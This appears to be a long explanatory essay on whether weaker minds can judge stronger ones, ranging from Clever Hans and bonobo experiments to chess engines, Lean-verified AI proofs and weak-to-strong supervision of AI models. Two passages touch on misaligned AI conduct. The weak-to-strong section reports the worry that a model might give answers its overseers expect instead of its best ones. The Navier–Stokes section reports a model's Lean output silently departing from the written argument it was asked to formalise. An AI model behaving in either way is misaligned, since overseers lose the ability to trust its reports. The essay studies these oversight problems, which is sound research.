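The judge doesn't always have to understand the terms. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. A judge who has never heard of "left adjoints" can still see whether a conclusion follows from three statements about them, just as anyone can see that if all blims are grue and this is a blim, then it is grue. So a person might be able to check reasoning that uses concepts closed to them, in McGinn's sense, if the reasoning is formal. Irving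 and colleagues say that much human reasoning isn't formal, and that their result may not hold where people can't formalise the standards they judge by.

Debate does have one advantage when the question is loosely defined, which is that a debater can raise a consideration the judge has overlooked, as long as she can see why it matters once she hears it. In another of the paper's examples, the judge asks where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which the judge hadn't thought of but immediately sees is important.

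That may be enough even when the stronger mind's reasons are out of reach. In Conitzer's example, humans bred anteaters in order to kill them, and the ants could never have understood such a farm. But the ants knew what an anteater was, and if they could have asked how many would be near the colony next year, a truthful answer would have warned them. The horse can't ask about the debt either, but it would do just as well to ask where it will be sleeping on Friday.

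## Do animals and people recognise minds more able than their own?

Researchers have studied how horses ask people for carrots. These experiments are better evidence than anecdotes for what a horse knows about its owner, including whether it recognises him as more capable than itself. People are worth testing too, because someone who can't tell which of two advisers is more able doesn't know whose forecasts to rely on.

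### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, believed he had taught his horse Hans to do arithmetic. If someone asked Hans to add three and four, he tapped seven times with his right forefoot. He also seemed to read, know the calendar and recognise musical notes. Von Osten never charged admission, and Hans answered strangers even when his owner was away, so a deliberate trick seemed unlikely.

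In *Clever Hans* (1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst compared questions whose answers the questioner knew with questions whose answers he didn't. When Hans was shown cards with numbers on them, he tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials if the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 if nobody else could see the card. In another test, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered a second, so that only Hans had heard both. Hans gave the right sum 3 times out of 31, compared with 29 out of 31 when the men knew the answer.

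Hans also had to see the questioner to answer correctly. With large blinkers on, he got 2 of 35 answers right when he certainly couldn't see the questioner. When the questioner stepped into view, he was right in 89% of 56 trials.

Pfungst found the explanation by watching von Osten. People who asked Hans a question leaned forward slightly to watch his hoof, and he began to tap. When he reached the number they expected, they jerked their heads up slightly, and he stopped about a third of a second later. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. If he bent to write a note, Hans started tapping although nobody had asked him anything. If Pfungst asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20.

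Hans had learned which movements to follow to get bread and carrots. He tried hard to see the questioner whenever the blinkers were on, but this doesn't show that he recognised the man as the one who could add. He also tapped for people who didn't know the answer, and for a man who was only writing a note, so nothing suggests that he could tell a person who knew the sum from one who didn't. Pfungst concluded that the horse "knows nothing of human purposes".

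Even so, Hans noticed something about these people that they didn't know about themselves. Pfungst became aware of his own head movements only after he had seen von Osten's, and one visitor who had learned what to look for still couldn't detect his own. So a less capable mind can know something about a more capable one that the latter has missed, at least when it is as visible as a nod.

The people made the opposite mistake and credited Hans with their own abilities. Pfungst's remedy resembles the wine pourer's precaution of pouring out of sight. A questioner can test whether another mind can work something out by asking a question without knowing the answer, then finding out the answer afterwards.

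### What horses and bonobos know about what people know

Horses respond to human facial expressions as well as posture. In 2016 Amy Smith and colleagues at the University of Sussex showed 28 horses large photographs of happy and angry human faces, and the horses' heart rates rose faster when they saw the angry ones. This supports the common belief that horses notice moods, though a horse can find an angry face alarming without knowing what the person is angry about.

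Ringhofer and Yamamoto (2016), in *Domestic horses send signals to humans*, tested whether horses also take account of what a person has seen. They used eight thoroughbreds from Kobe University's riding club, each with a student who looked after it. While the student was away, an assistant showed the horse a carrot and hid it in a covered bucket that the horse couldn't get into. The student then came back, stood just outside the paddock and read a book for a minute, ignoring the horse.

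The horses spent longer looking at and touching the student when a carrot was hidden than when there was none. If a carrot was hidden but no student came, they stayed near the bucket. In a second experiment, the student sometimes watched the assistant hide the carrot. The horses looked at and touched the student less when he or she had watched.

Ringhofer and Yamamoto think that horses may be able to connect what a person saw earlier with what the person knows now, but the evidence is thin. Each horse went through each version only once, and even a unanimous preference among eight horses would arise by chance one time in 128. The students who saw the carrot go in had also just spent half a minute at the paddock, so the horses may have found them less interesting when they came back. Ringhofer and Yamamoto doubt this explanation, because the horses were watching the assistant at the time and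 couldn't interact with the student.

Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, ran a better-controlled experiment, but with only three animals. Each bonobo watched an experimenter hide food under one of three cups. A second experimenter, whom the bonobo knew as a helpful partner, sat across the table behind a barrier. In half of the test trials the barrier had a window through which the partner could see where the food went, and in the other half it was solid. The experimenters then removed the barrier, and the partner spent ten seconds looking over the cups and wondering aloud where the food was. He did this in both conditions, so his behaviour did not show the bonobo whether he knew.

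Each bonobo had 24 trials of each kind. The odds that a bonobo would point at a cup, right or wrong, were about 3.5 times higher when the partner hadn't seen the food, although with so few animals the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 8. The bonobos also pointed sooner in those trials. One of them, Nyota, took part in a further test and pointed less when nobody sat opposite, so he wasn't just reaching for the food. Catherine Crockford, of the French research organisation CNRS, told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of the three showed the effect.

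Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, disagree with this reading of the pointing. They imagine a prisoner chained up in a dungeon, with the key lying outside the window. If a stranger walks past, the prisoner will bang on the window and point at the key without any idea what the stranger knows. A bonobo might likewise point because it doesn't know what its partner will do, rather than because it thinks he is ignorant.

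Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, suggests that rewards explain the bonobos' pointing. In earlier practice trials, they had learned that a partner who saw the food would hand it over whether or not they pointed. If the partner hadn't seen the food and the bonobo didn't point, the partner had to guess among three cups, so the bonobo got the food only a third of the time. Townrow and Krupenye found no sign that the bonobos learned to point more as the trials went on. That makes Tauzin's explanation less likely, but the bonobos may still have been following habits they had formed with people before the study.

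In their *Reply to Royka and Santos* (2025), Townrow and Krupenye accept that this experiment alone can't rule out the dungeon explanation. They also welcome Royka and Santos's proposal to test whether apes are surprised when an ignorant person finds food on the first try in one of fifty possible places. An ape that was surprised would have expected the person to fail. People reason in much the same way when they infer from someone's long run of right answers that the person knows something they themselves don't.

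In all of these experiments, the animal can locate a carrot or treat better than the person can, so they test whether the animal notices that the person knows less. To recognise a person as more capable, an animal would have to treat the person as able to do something the animal can't.

The Kobe horses came closest to recognising a more able mind. Left alone, they stood by the bucket, but when the student was there they went and touched the student. They may have done this because they took the student to be better than they were at getting carrots out of buckets, or simply because they had learned that food comes from students, who fed them four times a day. Either way, they went to the right place for help, and for that one task they behaved as if they had recognised the more capable party. None of this suggests that a horse has any idea of a person's reasons, such as why the student had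 a book or why an owner might sell.

### Judging a stranger's intelligence

People can think that someone is cleverer than they are, and often do within minutes of meeting them. *Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study by Christoph Heine and colleagues of how accurate such judgements are. They asked 198 people, most of them students, to watch 50 one-minute videos of strangers who had taken intelligence tests. The strangers read out a weather report, for example, or explained what "symmetry" means. After each video, the judges rated the stranger's intelligence on a five-point scale. The judges also took the same tests.

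More intelligent judges were only slightly more accurate. A contributor to RiotIQ's *The good judge of intelligence*, an online discussion of the study, gives the correlation as about 0.21. If that is right, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen judges would be the more accurate one only about 57% of the time. The conclusion in the discussion's opening post, that "it takes one to know one", seems much too strong for so weak a link. Skill at reading emotions helped about as much as intelligence did.

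The accurate judges relied mainly on how clearly the strangers pronounced their words, their vocabulary and what they said. A judge can notice clear speech without being able to explain symmetry, which may be why less intelligent judges did nearly as well. But a judge who relies on clear speech would underestimate a very intelligent person who mumbles.

Heine's measure of accuracy covers all 50 strangers together, so a judge could score well by telling slow people from average ones, even if he saw no difference in intelligence among the people cleverer than himself.

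Earlier studies of first impressions gave mixed results. According to a review in *Predicting Intellectual Ability and Scholastic Outcomes with a Single Item* (2014), people have judged strangers' intelligence better than chance after watching them for less than five seconds, but failed when they had only a written transcript of a conversation. That failure is surprising if vocabulary and content matter as much as they did for Heine's judges. Perhaps people reveal less of their ability in ordinary conversation than when they have to explain a concept. Driebe, Sidari and colleagues, in *Intelligence can be detected but is not found attractive*, also found that people can detect intelligence, both in videos and face to face. But in *Intelligence is an illusion*, 161 students at Oregon State University each rated six others after a five-minute group conversation, and the correlation between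 ratings and test scores was 0.12, too small to distinguish from chance.

Knowing someone longer seems to help a great deal. *Predicting Intellectual Ability* also reports on about a hundred children aged three or four whose preschool teachers rated their intellectual capacity after working with them for at least five months. The ratings correlated 0.69 with the children's IQ scores at 11 and 0.67 with their scores at 18. They also improved on predictions from an IQ test the children took at four. But these were adults judging small children, and we wouldn't expect the children to rank their teachers as accurately.

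### Weak students who marked better work

*Unskilled and Unaware of It*, a 1999 paper by the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning, dealt partly with how people judge those more able than themselves. In its third study, 84 Cornell students took a grammar test and estimated how they compared with other students. On average, the lowest-scoring quarter did better than only about 10% of the group, but they thought their grammar was better than that of about 67% of other students.

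A few weeks later, 17 of these students came back and marked five tests by other students, which Kruger and Dunning had chosen to show the range of scores. The 17 then estimated their own standing again. Although they had now seen work much better than their own, they didn't lower their estimates significantly. When 19 of the best students did the same exercise, they raised their estimates, apparently because they had previously assumed that the others were about as good as they were.

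Kruger and Dunning's explanation was that people need the same knowledge to recognise correct grammar as to write it. For example, a student who believes that "between you and I" is correct would mark a better student's "between you and me" as a mistake, and think more highly of his own grammar as a result.

The weak students could still tell better work from worse to some extent. The marks they gave had a correlation of 0.37 with the true scores, compared with 0.66 for the strong students. But they failed to use this ability to judge where they themselves stood. To recognise a mind as more capable than one's own, one has to both judge the quality of work and place oneself by it.

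Statisticians and psychologists have criticised the broader claim that unskilled people are especially bad at judging themselves. Suppose that nobody has any insight into their own ability and everyone guesses that they are better than 65% of people. The bottom quarter, who are better than 12.5% on average, will overestimate themselves by 52.5 points, while the top quarter, who are better than 87.5% on average, will underestimate themselves by 22.5. The bottom quarter will then seem to have less insight than the top, although everyone made the same guess. A weaker form of this pattern appears whenever estimates follow ability only loosely and most people think they are above average. In 2020 Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski analysed the intelligence and self-estimates of 929 people with methods meant to avoid the problem, and found little sign that less intelligent people were especially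 bad at judging themselves.

This criticism doesn't explain the marking exercise so easily, because there Kruger and Dunning compared each student's second estimate with the same student's first. The main weakness of that result is that it rests on 17 students. The students also had to work out for themselves which of the five tests were good, and they might have changed their minds if Kruger and Dunning had given them the true scores.

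Research by Ali Mahmoodi, Bahador Bahrami and colleagues, published in 2015, suggests that even this might not have been enough. They tested pairs of people in Denmark, Iran and China, who tried to spot a faint target on a screen and had to settle on a joint answer when they disagreed. After each trial, both people found out who had been right. The less accurate partner still gave too much weight to their own opinion, and the more accurate partner gave too much to the other's. They came closer to treating both opinions as equally good than their results justified. They made only partial use of a record like the one that let Plato's patient recognise a better doctor.

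A clear record of losses is harder to ignore. In Yudkowsky's story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a small-town chess player considers himself one of the top tier. A real player could hold that opinion for a long time by avoiding strong opponents and excusing each loss, but the excuses would become hard to believe after twenty losses in a row to the same person. The students marking grammar had no such record and had to judge the quality of the work directly.

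### Ranking world champions with a weaker program

Can a judge rank players stronger than itself by looking only at their moves? In 2006 the computer scientists Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko used the chess program CRAFTY to compare world champions of different periods, most of whom had never played each other. For each position, the program estimated the value of its own preferred move and of the move the champion had played. A champion's score was the average difference between the two, so a lower score meant better play.

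The chess program CRAFTY had a lower rating than many of the players it ranked, so Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) asked how trustworthy its rankings were. A program plays better when it searches further ahead, which means the same program can rank the players at both weaker and stronger levels of play. ChessBase's *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* explains that if the order of the players stays the same as the search gets deeper, a stronger program would probably have produced much the same order.

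A later paper, *Chess Performance Benchmarking*, however, calls the idea that CRAFTY could rank players better than itself counterintuitive and in need of justification, and points out that the order of the champions did vary with the depth of search. The two papers' descriptions can both be true if players with similar scores changed places while the larger gaps remained. A fault in CRAFTY's rules for evaluating positions could also distort the ranking at every depth, because it applies the same rules at the end of its search however far ahead it looks.

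A weak judge can rank strong players if its errors affect them all equally. Suppose one champion's moves really lose 0.10 pawns on average and another's lose 0.15, and CRAFTY's errors add 0.05 to both. The scores become 0.15 and 0.20, which are wrong but in the right order.

A simpler measure, the share of moves on which the program agrees with a player, shows when this works and when it fails. In an invented example, every position has one best move and four tempting mistakes. One player finds the best move 90% of the time, another 80%, and the program only 60%. If their errors are unrelated and spread evenly over the four mistakes, the program agrees with the first player 55% of the time, made up of 54% where both find the best move (0.9 × 0.6) and 1% where both make the same mistake (0.1 × 0.4 ÷ 4). By the same calculation, it agrees with the second player 50% of the time.

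The program therefore ranks the two players correctly, although it plays worse than either, but it needs many moves to do so. With 100 moves by each player, luck typically shifts the gap by about 7 percentage points, which could easily hide a difference of 5. With 10,000 moves each, luck shifts it by about 0.7 points.

The table adds two cases in which the program's errors do not cancel.

| How the errors are related | Agreement with the 90% player | Agreement with the 80% player |
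|---|---|---|
| All errors are unrelated | 55% | 50% |
| The program and the weaker player always make the same kind of mistake | 55% | 56% |
| Both players err only in positions where the program errs too | 62.5% | 65% |

In the second case, the weaker player comes out ahead because the program rates his mistakes as good moves. Adding more moves only makes the wrong ranking look more certain. Real chess programs may have similar biases. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* warns that a program trained on certain players' games may favour their style. Programs are also likely to score a quiet player higher than one who deliberately steers the game into difficult positions, even if the second player wins more often by doing so. ChessBase's *The quality of play at the Candidates* lists each player's score with an estimate of how complicated their games were, because players who prefer simple positions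 have fewer chances to go wrong.

Chess researchers can now avoid much of the problem by judging players with a program that plays better than any champion. Friedel (2017), in *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves*, reports that Jean-Marc Alliot used a strong program to analyse over two million positions from 26,000 games by world champions. He calculated, for example, that Magnus Carlsen would beat Vasily Smyslov by 57 points to 43. People ranking minds far more able than their own would have nothing comparable to rely on, unless they already trusted one of those minds.

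The third case in the table is the most worrying. The two players make no mistakes in positions the program understands, so they differ only in positions that are too hard for it. The better player finds more of the right moves in those positions, and each one lowers the program's rating of him. CRAFTY was close enough to the champions in strength to detect many of their real mistakes. No study of people or animals judging others has tested an observer facing a mind as far above people as people are above horses. Such a mind might make no mistakes that a person could see. Someone who compared two such minds by how often they agreed with him would tend to pick the worse one. A better test would be to have them play each other at something with a clear result.

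## Can people learn what a superhuman system knows?

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, and a score like that is enough to show which player is more capable. Learning what such programs know takes longer, and Go and chess players have worked on it ever since. Mathematicians faced a similar task in 2026, when AI systems began to produce proofs that nobody could read in full.

### Move 37

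Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of it than the other. On the 37th move of the second game against Lee, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones on the fourth. Michael Redmond, a professional player commentating in English, called it a very strange move, and his co-commentator, Chris Garlock, thought it was a mistake. One of AlphaGo's networks, trained on human games, calculated about a one in 10,000 chance that a person would play there.

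Players avoided such moves because they expected the opponent to push along the fourth line and secure a wide strip of territory at the edge, which seemed too much to give away. The usual explanation now is that AlphaGo's move was worth the territory it gave up, because the stone faced the centre and worked with its other stones across the board. Professionals have since played similar moves.

This explanation uses only concepts that players already had in 2016. They had always weighed territory at the edge against influence in the centre, and they seem to have misjudged this exchange. But the players supplied the explanation themselves. AlphaGo produced only a move and an estimated chance of winning, and people can find reasons for almost any move that wins. It would be better evidence of learning if players also chose better moves in positions that no program had shown them.

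### Better moves or copied moves?

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. The study covered 5.8 million moves played between 1950 and 2021. To judge each move, the researchers used a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the program's own choice, and compared the two. For example, if the program gives its own move a 52% chance and the player's move 49%, the player has lost three percentage points.

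Because a program did the scoring, players could have raised their scores just by memorising the openings it usually plays. So Shin and colleagues separated the moves that matched the program's choice from those that didn't. Players matched the program more often than before, but their other moves also improved and, by the researchers' estimate, accounted for roughly 60% of the gain. Moves that nobody had played before in the same position also became more common and became associated with better decisions.

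New moves are weaker evidence than they seem, because professionals may have found them at home with a program, and the game record wouldn't show it. They may also have copied a move that one program recommends but the scoring program ranks second. Still, copying probably can't explain everything, because most Go games reach a position nobody has seen before within a few dozen moves, and memory is little help after that. It is harder to be sure that the programs caused the improvement, since the study had no comparison group of professionals who never used them. Shin and colleagues claim only that the programs may have prompted it.

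### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Go players had to work out for themselves what the programs knew. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract ideas directly from a program and teach them to people. They used AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers treated a concept as a weighted sum of these numbers that is high when the concept is present. To find one, they took positions in which AlphaZero's search preferred one line of play to another, and looked for a sum that was higher along the preferred line. They didn't have to know beforehand what the sum meant in chess. If there were only three numbers, for example, the preferred line might give 5, 2 and 7, and the rejected line 5, 6 and 3.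 The third number minus the second would then be 5 for the preferred line and −3 for the rejected one, so this difference would be a candidate concept.

The researchers counted a concept as new to people only if patterns in the numbers from AlphaZero's own games could reproduce it more accurately than patterns in the numbers from human games. They also tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that did badly in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. If it didn't learn to choose the stronger version's moves, they dropped the concept.

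Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve a set of positions on their own. They studied the same positions with AlphaZero's moves and the lines of play behind them, then tried new positions that showed the same concepts. All four scored higher on the new positions than on the first set, by about 6 to 42 percentage points.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. Each grandmaster solved only a dozen or so positions at each stage, so the smallest gain was about one position. If the lesson had no effect and each player was as likely to improve as to get worse, all four would improve one time in sixteen. The study also had no control group. Grandmasters who spent the same time on ordinary AlphaZero games might have improved as much by learning to take seriously a kind of move they usually reject.

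Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's additional knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". Their experiment supports this at most for the concepts they tested. They had already removed every concept that the earlier version of AlphaZero failed to learn, so they did not test people on the concepts that were hardest to teach, which might have counted against their conclusion.

### Strategies that might not break into steps

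Xiu Li, a researcher at ByteDance, claims in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) that people can never understand some of the strategies a much more powerful system might use. To understand a strategy, Li argues, a person must break it into a chain of steps, each small enough for a human mind. A superhuman system could treat a very complicated change as a single step, and some of its strategies might not break down into human-sized steps. People could then confirm that such a strategy works, and memorise it, without learning why it works. Li calls this "Check-but-never-Know".

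Li presents the limit behind this claim as a proof from physics. It starts from Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information releases at least a certain tiny amount of heat. A brain with limited power can therefore erase only so many bits a second. But Li only postulates that this also limits the complexity of a single step of thought. The paper also assumes, rather than shows, that some strategies exceed this limit and can't be broken down.

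The numbers don't support the postulate either. Li puts the power of the human brain at about 20 watts. Under Landauer's principle, a brain using that much power at body temperature could erase nearly 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, the content of more than 800 trillion books of a million characters each. So this limit can't be why people find Go programs hard to follow. If real brains work far below the physical limit, as Li could reply, then finding their actual limit is a matter for psychology, and the paper doesn't measure it.

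Li's main example, move 37, is a poor one because Go players have since explained the move in terms of territory and influence. The 290-move win from an endgame database would have been a better example, since nobody has found an idea in it that works in other games. Some strategies may well have no short explanation, but it is unclear how much of a superhuman system's success depends on them.

### What a Lean check guarantees

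Mathematics is a better source of answers that people can check but not understand. Checking a proof is often much easier than finding one, and mathematicians can now leave most of the checking to a computer. A mathematician or an AI system writes the proof in Lean, a programming language in which every step must follow from axioms or earlier results. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of the software, called the kernel, checks the proof. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them.

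A successful check shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to make sure the statement is the one they meant. Suppose someone claims to have proved Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but has defined "prime" so loosely that every odd number counts as prime. The proof then takes one line, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number, and Lean would correctly accept it.

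This division of labour became important in September 2026, when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a written proof and a Lean version of a result about the equations for how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's result is that it can, at least when an outside force acts on the fluid. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another model took 17 hours to put it into Lean.

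On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Lean catches this kind of error, so it seems sensible to trust the unchecked results less, as OpenAI advised.

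Even a perfect check of a proof doesn't show how it was found. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises people to treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model. If people supplied a proof's main idea, the proof is just as valid, but it is weaker evidence of the model's ability.

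### When the explanation differs from the proof

Anyone who wants to learn from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result will presumably read the paper, because the Lean code is too hard to follow. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the paper and the code don't match.

They begin with a simple case of how this can happen. They took the true statement that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and wrote a false proof that factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0, this product is −1, but the original expression is 1. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it returned a correct proof using the right factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted that proof, but someone who took this as a check of the original argument would have missed the mistake.

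In the Navier–Stokes case, one step of the paper bounds the size of a function using four extra derivatives. The corresponding step in Lean uses five, which makes it weaker, and relies on a different calculation. In another step, both the estimate and the argument for it differ. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean check gives no assurance that the written proof is right, not that the proof is wrong.

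OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Anders Hansen, who co-wrote the paper, believes the Lean code solves the problem. If so, mathematicians know that the theorem is true but can't yet rely on the explanation that came with it. People also have to check a more capable system's explanations, and in this case the explanation is harder to check than the theorem.

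The same gap appeared in OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI announced in October that a model had put the theory on a sound mathematical footing, and asked five outside physicists to assess the result. On 10 November, they said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they had checked that the Lean statement matched the problem. They said that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

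### The Riemann hypothesis

The clearest case came ten days later, on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with its model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that certain solutions of an equation all lie on one line. If he was right, the number of primes below any given number stays as close as possible to the standard estimate. The proof consisted of a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean.

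A day later, volunteers and organisations that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they reported four checks:

1. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it carefully.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same file.
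3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The first and third checks address the danger in the Goldbach example, because Alpöge could not choose a convenient definition. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* later reported that nobody outside Alpöge's team had confirmed the statement, but the communities had already confirmed it. Oxford mathematician James Maynard told the New York Times that he was 98 or 99% certain the proof was correct.

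The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute offers a million dollars for each of seven problems, including this one, and its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. It was quicker with the Navier–Stokes problem, which it described in September as "apparently" settled. Alpöge and the New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster have since claimed that a flow can break down without any outside force. But Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that they hadn't yet released a file of numerical data that the proof needs, so nobody could fully check the proof.

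### Knowing that it is true without knowing why

Alpöge doesn't fully understand his own proof. He chose the general approach, but Claude supplied key steps, and he warned that his summary of those parts might make no sense. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it outrageous to release a proof in that state. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, but agreed that having a proof and understanding it are now different things. Almost nobody had doubted the hypothesis, but Maynard said mathematicians "really wanted to know why", because they hoped for ideas they could use elsewhere.

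Deutsch's universality implies that a person could, in principle, work through the whole proof. Reading its 17 million lines at ten seconds a line and forty hours a week would take about 23 years, and the reader might still not understand what any line was for.

The length of the code doesn't rule out a shorter explanation. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 129 pages long, and specialists have read and understood it. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that the Lean version Claude produced in 2026 has 13 million lines. So an argument that people already understood can become almost as long as Alpöge's when a machine writes out every step.

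Alpöge expects someone to find a simpler proof that makes most of his argument unnecessary. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already circulated a draft that explains the methods to other mathematicians. If mathematicians can turn the proof into ideas that work on other problems, that will be an example of people learning what a superhuman system found. If they fail after decades of trying, Li's claim will look more plausible, although failing to find a short explanation doesn't prove that none exists.

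## Can weaker judges check stronger AI systems?

Mathematicians could accept a proof that nobody had read in full because computer programs checked every step. Most questions can't be checked this way. If an AI system recommends a treatment or writes a million lines of code, someone less capable than the system may have to decide whether the work is good, and there may be no way to tell whether they decided correctly.

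Researchers study this problem by using a weak judge to stand in for people overseeing AI systems more capable than themselves. The judge is either a less capable AI model or a person who lacks the relevant knowledge. The judge trains or assesses a more capable model on questions whose answers the researchers know but hide from the judge. The researchers then use those answers to measure how well the training or assessment worked.

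### Students that outperform their teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a weak model could train a strong one. For each task, the OpenAI team took three steps:

1. They trained a small model, the *supervisor*, on correct answers and had it label new questions, mistakes included.
2. They trained a much larger model, the *student*, on the supervisor's labels.
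3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to estimate the best score it could reach.

They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (best score − supervisor's score).

If the supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct answers 80%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points between the supervisor and the copy, or 75% of the gap. A student that reproduced its supervisor's answers would recover none of it.

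Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, even though they were trained on labels that were often wrong. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model has already learned much about the task from the text it was first trained on, so the labels only have to show it which of its abilities to use. Suppose a supervisor marks sentences as grammatical or not, and its mistakes follow no pattern. The rules of grammar then fit its labels better than any other rule the student could easily learn. But if the supervisor always marks "between you and me" as wrong, the student can learn that mistake too.

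The students did pick up some mistakes, and they often picked up more as training went on. On language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. But the researchers could identify that moment only by using the correct answers, which people supervising a superhuman system would not have.

It helped much more to also reward the student during training for being confident in its own answers, even when the supervisor disagreed. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student gives it 90%. The method rounds the student's estimate up to 100% and, for the largest students, eventually gives it three quarters of the weight. The student's new target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, which is still close to its own estimate despite the supervisor's doubts. With the smallest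 supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on 22 language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

The method works when the student's answers are better than the supervisor's, as they usually were here. It would also make a student more confident in its mistakes, and a supervisor without the correct answers couldn't tell whether the student was confidently right or confidently wrong. The method made results worse in some experiments, for instance when the student was only slightly larger than the supervisor.

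Results were weakest on the task most like supervising an assistant, where the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Companies use such predictions to teach chatbots what counts as a good answer. Ordinary training on the supervisor's labels usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. An extra round of training on the replies, without the preferences, recovered another 10 to 20 percentage points.

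Burns and colleagues also explain why even the good results may be too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so a model with human supervisors might learn to give the answers those people expect instead of its best answers. The students in the experiments had no such practice at imitating small models. They had also been trained on plenty of text by people who could do the tasks, whereas nobody has written examples of superhuman work. The team partly tested this second worry with image models pretrained without labels, and these students still did much better than their supervisor, an older image classifier.

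*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization (2025)* proves that the student's errors depend on the supervisor's accuracy and on how well its confidence matches how often it is right. For some tasks, it also proves, under certain assumptions, that the student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. People could use this result to estimate the student's minimum improvement, because they can measure disagreement without knowing the correct answers. But a person facing a superhuman system would first have to know that the assumptions held.

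### Judges that make the same mistakes

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) repeated the training experiment with smaller, publicly available models. Averaged over 15 tasks and 12 pairs of models, the supervisors scored 79.2%, their students 82.5%, and the strong models trained on correct answers 86.3%. By these averages, the students recovered 3.3 of the 7.1 percentage points, or about 46% of the gap, between the supervisors and the strong models trained on correct answers.

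They also found that a weak supervisor can teach a strong model something new. The supervisors correctly answered some questions that the strong models got wrong even after training on correct answers. Strong models trained by those supervisors got 42% of these questions right. They also gained more from supervisors whose mistakes differed from their own. So a weaker judge can be useful because it makes different mistakes, even if it is worse overall.

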